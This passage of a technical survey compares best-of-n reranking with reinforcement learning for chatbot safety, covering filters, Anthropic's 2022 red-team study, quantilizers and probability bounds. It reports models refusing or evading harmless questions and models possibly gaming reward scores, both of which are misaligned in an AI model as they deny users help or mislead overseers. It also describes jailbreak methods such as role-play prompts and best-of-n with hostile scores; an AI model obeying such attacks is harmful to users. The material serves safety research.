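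The table doesn't show that steering by itself beats reranking. FUDGE did much worse than the reranker, and DIRECTOR with frozen weights did only slightly better. Most of DIRECTOR's lead depended on retraining the weights that its generator and classifier share. Human raters judged 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies safe, compared with 54 of the base model's, but they did not rate the reranker's replies.

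### A filter compared with training

Xu and colleagues compared selection with training more directly, because they used the same classifier for both. In their two-stage system, BlenderBot wrote one reply, and the classifier checked the user's message and the reply. If it flagged either, the system changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, as in "How about we talk about Gary Numan?" In the trained version, they put such changes of subject into BlenderBot's training data wherever the classifier flagged an example, then removed the classifier.

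Human judges rated the replies in 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot:

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| No safety measures | 55.0% |
| Classifier's decisions trained into the model | 75.6% |
| Same classifier used as a filter | 87.2% |
| Filter with a classifier trained on provocations | 94.4% |

Filtering beat training by about 12 points with the same classifier and by about 6 with a different one. The best filter was trained on provocations collected in the same way as the test, so its score of 94.4% is probably optimistic for new kinds of attack. In ordinary conversation, it changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, and people found the chatbot about as engaging as before. Banning offensive words during generation hardly helped, reducing the share of replies that a classifier flagged from 10% to 9.1% or 7.9%, depending on the word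 list.

The fallback ensures only that the user gets an inoffensive answer when the pool is empty. Changing the subject to Gary Numan would pass the safety test but would be a terrible reply to someone who had just mentioned suicide, a case that Xu and colleagues set aside.

They also pointed out that anyone who downloads an openly released model can remove a separate filter and run the generator without it. Training is harder to remove, so they hoped it would eventually match the filter's results.

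### What later assistants kept

Assistants developed after LaMDA and Sparrow kept the reward models but used them mainly in training, as Sparrow's developers had done with reinforcement learning. These assistants usually show the first reply they write. Reranking multiplies the computation needed for each message, which matters more to a service with hundreds of millions of users than to a research project. It is easier to justify where customers pay for extra computation, as in the "Pro" tiers that Lambert mentions.

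Filters with a fallback have also remained in use, as in Woebot's generative version and Iruda 2.0. Chat assistants now commonly search the web and show their sources, as LaMDA and Sparrow did. Companies publish little about how their products choose between drafts, so outsiders can't tell how many still generate several replies and pick one.

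## Anthropic's 2022 red-team comparison of best-of-16 and reinforcement learning

Sparrow's developers used reranking and reinforcement learning together. Anthropic compared the two methods in 2022, using the same kind of reward model for both. Best-of-16, the reranking version, was the hardest to provoke into harmful replies, but often because it avoided the question.

### Four versions under attack

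Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to misbehave. Each attempt was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the attacker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Attackers did not know which version of the chatbot they were attacking.

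The researchers built four versions at each of three sizes: 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

- The plain version was a language model with one example conversation in its input.
- The prompted version had 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The best-of-16 version drew 16 replies from the prompted model, scored them with a reward model of the same size, and showed the attacker the two scored least harmful.
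- The reinforcement-learning version started from the prompted model and trained it to earn high scores from the reward model.

| Attacks on each version | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Best-of-16 | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received almost half the attacks because the attackers' choices between its replies also served as training data for the reward model. The reward model also learned from separate comparisons of helpfulness, although Ganguli and colleagues call its output a harmlessness score.

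### Results on the two measures

The researchers measured safety by the attackers' ratings and by a harmlessness score, which was the lowest score the reward model gave any reply in a conversation.

| | Attackers' own ratings | Harmlessness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and prompted | Little difference between them, no clear trend with size | Little difference between them, no clear trend with size |
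| Best-of-16 | Hardest to attack, no clear trend with size | Hardest to attack at the two smaller sizes, no clear trend with size |
| Reinforcement learning | No clear trend with size | Harder to attack as it grew, level with best-of-16 at 52 billion |

The evidence that best-of-16 resisted attacks is fairly good, because it shows up in both measures. Reinforcement learning improved with model size only in the harmlessness scores, which the training was designed to raise. The larger models may have become safer, or they may have become better at getting high scores from the reward model. Best-of-16 had a similar advantage in those scores over the plain and prompted versions, because it used the same kind of score to choose its replies.

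The attackers' ratings don't have this problem, but they are noisy. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among them and the original attacker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The re-rated conversations all came from the largest prompted and reinforcement-learning models, so the reviewers did not check the ratings for best-of-16.

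Neither method made the chatbot safe. In one conversation, a best-of-16 model answered a harmful question, and its replies became reluctant only as the requests grew worse. Anthropic staff also got the reinforcement-learning model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the crowdworkers' data.

### How a harmlessness score favours refusals

Ganguli and colleagues write that the best-of-16 models "tend to be harmless by being evasive". This was their impression from reading the replies. They did not count refusals, so the size of the effect is unknown.

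Suppose a parent writes to the pharmacy: "My toddler may have swallowed one of my blood pressure tablets. How dangerous is that?" With invented scores, four of the drafts might compare like this:

| Draft | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't give medical advice." | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| "One tablet can be dangerous for a small child. Call poison control now." | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| "Which tablet was it?" | 0.8 | 0.9 |
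| "One tablet won't hurt. Wait and see." | −1.5 | 0.8 |

A selector that ranks drafts only by harmlessness shows the parent the refusal, even though the child could die as a result. If the refusal were not in the pool, the parent would get the right answer.

Drawing more drafts makes such a refusal more likely to be available. If a share $p$ of the generator's drafts are refusals, a pool of 16 contains at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$:

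| Share of drafts that refuse | At least one refusal in 16 | At least two refusals in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 1% |
| 5% | 56% | 19% |
| 10% | 81% | 49% |
| 20% | 97% | 86% |

If refusals always score highest, best-of-16 sampling turns a generator that refuses one time in ten into a chatbot that refuses about four times in five. Anthropic's attackers saw the top two replies, so they would have seen only refusals in about half of their turns. Anthropic's reward model was also trained to reward helpfulness, which should have limited refusals of ordinary questions. The risk of needless refusal is greatest for harmless questions that resemble an attack.

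Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why Anthropic's scores favoured refusals. Attackers always marked the more harmful of two replies, so the data taught the reward model what to avoid but very little about how to answer a difficult request well. "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a high score. They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps tried to talk the person out of it.

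Reinforcement learning caused the same problem. Some of Bai and colleagues' early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly corrected this by including more helpfulness prompts in training. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, adds that a model could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question, and attributes this to crowdworkers often rewarding evasive replies. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning refused harmless questions more often than models built with the paper's own method.

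Both methods amplify whatever the score rewards, so developers can reduce evasiveness by changing the score. The rating guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) gives a harmlessness score of 0 to a bare refusal that offers no useful next step. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a second language model to detect refusals of harmless prompts and lowers the reward for those refusals.

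### Does the experiment show that selection is safer?

Ganguli and colleagues trained the reward model on attacks against the prompted model. Best-of-16 sampled its candidate replies from that same model, so the reward model was scoring text similar to its training data. Reinforcement learning changed how the chatbot wrote, so the reward model had to score replies that were less like that data.

Nakano and colleagues suggest this as one reason selection beat reinforcement learning in their question-answering system. People preferred the best of 64 drafts to a single draft from the same model 68% of the time, while reinforcement learning produced only a slight improvement and added little when combined with selection. They also note that reinforcement learning, unlike selection, needs careful tuning.

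Using the same reward model for both methods doesn't make a comparison neutral. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can produce worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

The pool of attackers was also narrower than its size suggests, since about 50 people made some 80% of the attacks. Some attackers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. The main patterns remained when Ganguli and colleagues accounted for differences in the attackers' skill, so it is unlikely that best-of-16 simply faced weaker attackers. This check can't show how the versions would have handled kinds of attack that nobody tried, such as requests for malicious code.

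The researchers tested only best-of-16, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing from four drafts would have been nearly as safe, or choosing from 64 much safer. Bai and colleagues did compare 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts, but only for helpfulness, and crowdworkers clearly preferred replies chosen from more drafts. In a rough comparison across different datasets, Anthropic's later reinforcement-learning models were about as helpful as best-of-64, or more helpful.

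### Paying at run time or during training

A best-of-16 system also needs a second model while in use, so its generator and selector together have twice the stated number of parameters. The larger increase is in computation, because the system writes and scores 16 drafts for each reply. If writing a draft and scoring it each take computation in proportion to a model's size, best-of-16 takes about 32 times as much computation as a single reply from the same generator.

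By this estimate, the smallest best-of-16 system used more computation per reply than the largest reinforcement-learning model ($2.7 \times 32 \approx 86$, against 52). But their harmlessness scores were similar, because best-of-16 scores hardly changed with size and reinforcement learning had caught up at 52 billion parameters. If computation per reply is fixed, the harmlessness scores therefore give developers no clear reason to prefer selection, although the attackers' ratings still do.

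The extra work causes a delay that users notice. A chatbot that writes one reply can display it word by word, but a reranker must finish and score its drafts before it shows anything. Anthropic's crowdworkers complained that the selection models were slow, and Bai and colleagues raised their pay to compensate.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training but adds almost none afterwards. Bai and colleagues used about 506,000 prompts in one set of training runs. If training on each prompt took ten times the computation of writing one reply, a run would take as much computation as writing about 5 million replies. Best-of-16 uses the equivalent of 31 extra replies every time it answers, so reinforcement learning would use less computation overall after roughly 160,000 answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number very quickly, while a small pharmacy's might take years.

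Reranking becomes more attractive if the developer keeps revising the goal, because a reranker can use a new reward model as soon as it is ready. With reinforcement learning, the chatbot has to be trained again each time. For part of the project, Anthropic updated its reward models and retrained its chatbots about once a week.

### Comparisons from 2026

Later experiments do not always reproduce the 2022 ranking. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared best-of-n with two training methods, Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO, on 1,024 prompts, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning to make replies helpful while limiting their average harm. SafeDPO has a similar goal but trains directly on people's choices.

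Safe-RLHF achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness according to both the specialised reward models and GPT-4o-mini. The reward models scored best-of-n as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two methods roughly equal. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, so it may have been grading general quality more than safety.

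The selector in this experiment ranked each reply by

$$\text{helpfulness} - \lambda \times \text{harm}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of harm. The researchers calculated a value of 0.6 for the Llama model from a small set of prompts and also tried 2. In the pharmacy example, treat harm as the negative of the harmlessness score. At 0.6, the advice to call poison control wins by 2.6 to 1.74. At 2, the refusal wins by 5.1 to 4.0. The experiment showed a similar pattern when the reward models did the grading: raising $\lambda$ to 2 made replies less helpful and only marginally less harmful.

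More drafts can also make selection less safe. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, generated 256 draft replies to each of 714 harmful or manipulative prompts. A safety filter removed the drafts it flagged as unsafe, and a reward model selected one of the rest. With one reward model, the share of selected replies that a separate classifier flagged as unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. The drafts and filter were the same for both reward models, so the difference came from which of the remaining replies each one scored highest.

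Neither experiment measured how often the systems refused harmless questions. Best-of-n's helpfulness ratings in Chittepu and colleagues' comparison are only indirect evidence about refusals, because a reply can be unhelpful without being a refusal. It is therefore still unknown whether best-of-n is more evasive than an equally safe trained model. To test this, researchers would need to give both systems the same attacks and the same harmless questions that sound dangerous.

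Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, instead added selection to models after safety training. These models often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same harmful prompt. The selector drew eight replies and chose the one whose internal representation least resembled that of the model before safety training. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% on models that had also undergone reinforcement learning. For the models without reinforcement learning, scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by about 8% and 11%.

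The choice of selector again made a large difference. Picking the replies that the models were most certain of increased successful attacks by 46% to 87%.

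## How far best-of-n can move a model, and what that guarantees

In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, a badly chosen selector nearly doubled the number of successful attacks. With eight drafts per message, no selector could have raised the rate more than eightfold, because a selector can only return one of the base model's drafts. Developers can calculate this limit for any best-of-n system without knowing anything about the reward model.

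### A limit that holds for every selector

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the base model's replies to the pharmacy's customer recommends a fatal dose. Call this probability $\varepsilon$. The system can show such a reply only if at least one of the $n$ drafts contains it. Each draft avoids it with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so all $n$ independent drafts avoid it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This gives

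$$P(\text{fatal advice shown}) \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \le n\varepsilon$$

For best-of-16, the middle expression is $1 - 0.9999^{16} \approx 0.0016$, or 0.16%. A selector that picks the fatal advice whenever it appears would reach this figure, and no selector can exceed it, even one that uses a reward model trained to harm customers.

The simpler figure $n\varepsilon$ does not require the drafts to be independent, because the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. It also covers pools like Sparrow's, whose eight candidates came from different inputs, if the developer adds the eight probabilities instead of multiplying one of them by eight.

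A reasonable selector does much better than the limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular reply $y$ when no two replies have the same score:

$$P_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that one draft scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ drafts do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting the cases where every draft scores strictly lower leaves the cases where $y$ wins. This formula gives 0.16% again if the reward model ranks the fatal advice at the top, but only about one in 20 million if it ranks the advice in the middle.

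The developer still needs to know $\varepsilon$, which depends on the user's message as well as the model. A manipulative message might raise it from one in 10,000 to one in ten, and a system choosing from 16 drafts could then return the bad reply up to 81% of the time. Users can also do the selecting themselves. Even at one in 10,000, someone who asks for 10,000 single replies and keeps the worst has a 63% chance of getting the fatal advice. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers already use best-of-n with a hostile score to get past a model's safeguards.

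The limit saves testing for a developer who expects to replace the selector often. To guarantee that no selector can push a best-of-16 system's failure rate above 0.1%, the developer needs a base model that fails less than once in 16,000 drafts. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 48,000 test drafts without a failure. Testing the finished system for a 0.1% failure rate takes only about 3,000 replies, but the developer has to repeat the test whenever the selector changes. In both cases, the test messages must resemble the ones that users will send.

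### From one reply to a whole conversation

If $\varepsilon$ stays at one in 10,000 for each of 20 turns, the chance of seeing the fatal advice at least once is at most

$$1 - 0.9999^{16 \times 20} \approx 3.1\%$$

compared with 0.2% for the base model alone. A service that answers a million such messages a day would expect about 100 fatal replies from the base model and up to 1,600 from best-of-16.

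The calculation is less reassuring when harm builds up over several replies. Suppose one draft in ten encourages a customer to put off seeing a doctor, and the customer is harmed only after five such replies in a row. The base model produces all five in one conversation in 100,000. A selector that favours such replies will find at least one among 16 drafts 81% of the time, so it can produce five in a row with probability $0.815^5 \approx 36\%$.

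Best-of-16 can multiply the probability of a reply by up to 16 at each turn, so over five turns it can multiply the probability of a particular sequence of replies by up to $16^5$, or about a million. The chosen replies also become part of the base model's context. They may lead it into conversations that it would rarely have reached by itself, where the $\varepsilon$ measured in ordinary conversations no longer applies.

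### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), arrived at a similar limit from a more general problem. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score may find a harmful action that the score's designer failed to anticipate. Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighting each action by its probability under a base distribution. That distribution could, for example, reflect how likely a person would be to take each action.

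For a chatbot, the actions are replies and the base distribution $Q$ can be the base model's. The replies in the top tenth have a combined probability of 0.1 under $Q$. Choosing only from these makes each of them ten times as likely and reduces all the others to zero. If $c(y)$ is a hidden cost of reply $y$ that the score misses, and costs are never negative, then

$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{top } q} \frac{Q(y)}{q}\, c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_{y} Q(y)\, c(y)$$

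The sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. Choosing from the top 10% therefore raises the expected cost at most tenfold, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. Best-of-n makes each reply at most $n$ times as likely, so by the same argument its expected cost is at most $n$ times the base model's.

The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is safe enough for the developer to accept up to $1/q$ times as much harm. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong essay, defends this assumption for cases where people demonstrate a task, arguing that designers may leave some failures out of the score but probably won't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This defense is weaker for a language model trained on internet text, because some of that text was written by people who would not be trusted with the task.

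The essay also examines the assumption that the score can miss harms but not benefits. Suppose half of the base model's drafts do hidden good and half do equal hidden harm, so the average hidden effect is zero. A selector could discard the good drafts and keep the harmful ones. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

Taylor's choice of the top fraction follows from imagining an opponent who can distribute hidden costs across replies in any way that keeps the base distribution's expected cost the same. The opponent would put all the cost on the reply whose probability had risen by the largest factor, so only a cap on that factor protects the developer. Under a cap of $1/q$, the developer gets the highest average score by raising the probabilities of the best-scoring replies by the full factor until those replies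 account for all the probability, which is what a quantilizer does.

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where harm can build up as it did in the pharmacy's five-turn conversation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by adding a penalty to the reward, and gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model in which each action affects the situation for the next one. A conversation fits this description, but there are far too many possible exchanges to list each as a separate state.

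### Win rate and divergence

Best-of-n also has two standard measures of its effect on ordinary replies. The win rate is the probability that its reply scores higher than a single draft from the base model. To calculate it, draw $n+1$ drafts, give $n$ of them to the selector and keep the last one for comparison. If no two drafts have the same score, each is equally likely to be the highest. The spare draft is the highest with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the selector wins with probability

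$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Best-of-16 wins 94.1% of the time and best-of-64 wins 98.5% by the selector's own scores, but people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers only 68% of the time.

The KL divergence follows from the same ranking. Give each reply a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest score. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The highest of $n$ drafts falls below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

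$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1} \ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The $-1/n$ is the average of $\ln u$ for the winning draft. For $n = 16$, the divergence is $2.773 - 0.938 \approx 1.84$ nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be much smaller. In the earlier example with two equally likely replies to the pharmacy's customer, best-of-16 almost always gives the warning, so its divergence is about 0.69 nats, the most that example allows. The formula gives 1.84 and keeps rising as $n$ grows.

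The gap appears because many percentiles belong to the same reply. Choosing the highest of $n$ percentiles shifts the distribution of percentiles by exactly the amount in the formula. When several percentiles give the same reply, the shift in the distribution of replies can be smaller, and it can never be larger, because merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. Ties also lower the win rate. With the two pharmacy replies, it approaches 75% instead of 100% as $n$ grows, because half the comparison drafts also contain the warning and count as draws.

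For long replies the formula is usually accurate, since the model hardly ever writes the same paragraph twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely reply. If that probability is at most one in a million, the error for best-of-16 is less than 0.0005 nats. But when they asked Google's Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already quite inaccurate at about 20 drafts. Earlier studies that used the formula overstated how far best-of-n moves from its base model, so they understated how much it gains for a given divergence.

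The two measures disagree about whether a quantilizer is better than best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that draws replies until one reaches a set score, which amounts to quantilizing. If a fraction $q$ of drafts pass, the procedure has a win rate of $1 - q/2$, a divergence of $\ln(1/q)$, and an average of $1/q$ draws. Here is how it compares with best-of-16:

| Method | Win rate | Divergence (nats) | Largest increase in any reply's probability | Average drafts |
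|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 16 times | 16 |
| Quantilizer, top 1/16 | 96.9% | 2.77 | 16 times | 16 |
| Quantilizer with the same divergence as best-of-16 | 92.0% | 1.84 | 6.3 times | 6.3 |

The quantilizer wins more often than best-of-16 at the same cap and average computation, but best-of-16 wins more often at the same divergence. A developer worried about rare disasters should care more about the cap, while one who wants to preserve the model's general behaviour has more reason to watch the divergence.

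The passing score also has to suit each message. If a fixed score lets through only one draft in 10,000 for a difficult question, the system will draw 10,000 drafts on average and can make a reply 10,000 times as likely. Stopping after 16 draws and showing one of them would again cap that increase at 16 times.

### Why a KL budget guarantees less

Developers who use reinforcement learning often report how far training has moved the model in nats. Suppose the pharmacy lets a trained model move by 1.84 nats, the same as best-of-16. To make the fatal advice as common as possible within this budget, an opponent would raise its probability from $\varepsilon$ to some $p$ and scale down all the other replies equally. The divergence would be

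$$p \ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001 and $p$ = 0.26, this comes to

$$0.26 \ln 2600 + 0.74 \ln\frac{0.74}{0.9999} \approx 2.04 - 0.22 = 1.82 \text{ nats}$$

which is just within the budget. The trained model could therefore recommend a fatal dose to about 26% of customers, while best-of-16 could do so to at most 0.16%. The difference is just as large at other values of $n$:

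| Drafts | Divergence (nats) | Fatal advice, best-of-n with the worst selector | Fatal advice, worst model with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% | 11% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% | 26% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.64% | 42% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.5% | 57% |

KL divergence is an average of logarithms. Making a reply 2,600 times as likely raises the logarithm of its probability by only about 7.9, and the average includes that increase only for the 26% of customers who receive the reply. The rest of the model's behaviour barely changes, so the total looks modest.

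Even without an opponent, training would push the model toward the same result if the reward model scored the fatal advice 1 and every other reply 0, because making that one reply more common would be the best use of the budget. A best-of-16 selector with the same faulty scores would give the fatal advice at most 0.16% of the time.

Defenders of training have a good reply, which is that developers usually set a price on divergence and not just a budget. The policy that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence has a known form:

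$$P(y) = \frac{Q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's replies. Statisticians call this a tilted distribution. If every score lies between 0 and $R$, the exponential is at most $e^{R/\beta}$ and $Z$ is at least 1. No reply can then become more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely, so the optimal trained model has a cap too.

The size of this cap depends heavily on $\beta$. In the 26% example, where $R$ is 1, $\beta$ is about 0.12 and the cap is about 3,500. A cap of 16 would require a $\beta$ of about $0.36R$, while a $\beta$ of $0.1R$ gives a cap of 22,000. Huang and colleagues note that this exponential growth also makes the tilted distribution hard to reproduce by selection, since a sampler may need on the order of $e^{R/\beta}$ drafts.

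The cap on a trained model also depends on conditions that best-of-n does not require. Reward models often give unbounded scores, so the developer has to clip them. The formula also describes the exact optimum, which training only approximates. An engineer can confirm best-of-n's cap by checking that the code draws $n$ replies and returns one of them.

### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade-off

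Despite this difference in the worst case, best-of-n and KL-constrained training often give similar results. For a fixed divergence, the policy with the highest win rate weights each percentile $u$ in proportion to $e^{cu}$, with $c$ chosen to match that divergence. At best-of-16's divergence of 1.84 nats, $c$ is about 17 and this policy's win rate is $1 - 1/17.03$, or 94.13%, compared with 94.12% for best-of-16. With four drafts, the gap widens to 0.4 percentage points, at 80.4% against 80%.

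Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, explain the similarity. They show that best-of-n is essentially the policy that reinforcement learning would produce after a particular change to the scores that leaves their order intact. For scores without ties, the logarithm of the percentile is one such change. Best-of-n gives each percentile the density

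$$nu^{n-1} = n\, e^{(n-1)\ln u}$$

which is a tilted distribution with $\ln u$ as the score and $1/(n-1)$ as $\beta$. The selector looks only at the order of the drafts, so replacing the original scores with $\ln u$ makes no difference to its choice.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that best-of-n is also nearly optimal for the original scores when replies are very long. The proof makes two simplifying assumptions, that each token is independent of the ones before it and that the reward is a sum of separate rewards for the tokens. Under these conditions, best-of-n with $n = e^{\Delta}$ achieves almost the same average reward as the optimal trained policy with a budget of $\Delta$ nats. They also show that any method that nearly matches the optimal reward within the same budget must produce nearly the same distribution of replies.

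In real language models, each word depends on earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens. The reward must still be a sum of local scores, which might suit a penalty for repeated words but not a judgement of whether a whole answer is correct. The divergence between the two methods, divided by the length of the reply, shrinks to zero as the reply gets longer.

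For a fixed shift per token, the number of drafts these theorems require grows exponentially with the length of the reply. In an example from Yang and colleagues with ten tokens and a shift of 0.11 nats per token, $n$ is about 3, and best-of-n comes very close to the optimum. The same shift per token in a reply of 200 tokens would require $e^{22}$, or about 3.6 billion, drafts. A practical system with 16 drafts can make only a much smaller change to each token.

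Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when the two methods match exactly for a single choice. The scores must follow an exponential curve below some maximum, with the highest scores the most common. Equivalently, the score must be a constant plus a multiple of $\ln u$. There is no reason to expect a reward model's scores to follow that curve, so an exact match would be a coincidence.

### Soft best-of-n

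*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example where best-of-n falls well short. There are only three possible replies, and the best one is both rare and much better than the others. The table compares best-of-4 with the tilted policy that has the same divergence, about 0.42 nats:

| | Score | Base model | Best-of-4 | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst reply | 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 47% |
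| Middle reply | 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Best reply | 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 34% |
| Average score | | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Much of best-of-4's divergence comes from replacing the worst reply with the middle one, which is only slightly better. Best-of-4 ranks drafts by score but ignores how far apart the scores are. The optimal policy uses the size of the differences and concentrates on the best reply. In this example, best-of-n needs about 50 drafts to come close to the optimum.

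Soft best-of-n also draws $n$ replies, but then chooses among them at random, with high-scoring drafts more likely to win:

$$P(\text{choose draft } i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

The setting $\lambda$ works like the temperature in token sampling. Values near zero give ordinary best-of-n, and very high values give the base model's behaviour. If two drafts score 0.8 and 0.2, the method picks the higher-scoring one 77% of the time with $\lambda$ = 0.5 and 99.8% of the time with $\lambda$ = 0.1.

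As $n$ grows, the output approaches the tilted policy in which $\lambda$ takes the place of $\beta$. For scores between 0 and 1, the remaining divergence is at most

$$\frac{1}{n} \sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

For 16 drafts and $\lambda$ = 0.5, this bound is 0.09 nats, so the approximation is good. For $\lambda$ = 0.1, it is 344 nats, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. Developers can therefore use a few drafts to imitate a lightly trained model, but not a heavily trained one.

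Although soft best-of-n chooses with some randomness, it still returns one of its $n$ drafts, so it can make the fatal advice at most $n$ times as likely. It offers a second way to adjust the system under the same limit.

The only setting in ordinary best-of-n is $n$, and raising it has a slow effect. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives a rough formula for converting $n$ to an equivalent $\beta$, though it relies on strong assumptions. By that formula, best-of-16 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.62 times the spread of the base model's scores, and best-of-1,024 to about 0.32 times. A trainer can halve $\beta$ by changing one setting and training again, but getting roughly the same effect from best-of-16 would require 1,024 drafts for every message instead of 16.

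### Good replies that the base model rarely writes

The limit that makes fatal advice rare also applies to good replies. If only one draft in 10,000 gives the correct answer, even a perfect selector with 16 drafts will show it at most 0.16% of the time. Raising the chance to 50% takes about 6,900 drafts, and raising it to 95% takes about 30,000.

Improvement slows even when good replies are less rare. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that if the true quality of the base model's drafts follows a bell curve, a perfect selector choosing among $n$ drafts can improve on the average draft by at most $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations. This limit is 2.4 standard deviations for 16 drafts, 3.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for a million. Real selectors make mistakes, and with enough drafts these mistakes can make the chosen replies worse.

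Rare good replies are also hard to recognise. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's error by its average squared error over the base model's drafts. If a reply makes up one draft in 10,000, mistakes about it contribute almost nothing to that average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model could score that reply 0 instead of 1 and still have a root-mean-square error of only 0.01.

They turn this into a limit on every method that works by drawing replies from the base model and scoring them, including methods more sophisticated than best-of-n. Suppose the ideal system would always give a reply that has probability $g$ under the base model. In the worst case, the selection system's average true reward falls short of the ideal by at least

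$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{\text{root-mean-square error}}{\sqrt{g}}$$

If the error is 0.01 and $g$ is one in 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. More drafts cannot remove it, because the scores don't contain enough information to identify the right reply.

The pharmacy might have this problem if a manufacturer recalled a blood pressure tablet last week. A model trained before the recall will almost never mention it, and the selector can't add the warning to a draft. If staff put the recall notice in the model's input, many of the drafts would include the warning. Staff could also write a reply, check its wording in advance, and add it to the pool for questions about that tablet, where the selector could choose it every time.

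Training can raise the probability of a rare reply much further than best-of-16 can. The calculation showing that fatal advice could reach 26% within a budget of 1.84 nats also applies to a correct answer. Training has to sample the answer first, but a run that samples 500,000 replies to questions of this kind will produce a one-in-10,000 answer about 50 times and can make it more likely each time.

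## What happens when the selector is wrong

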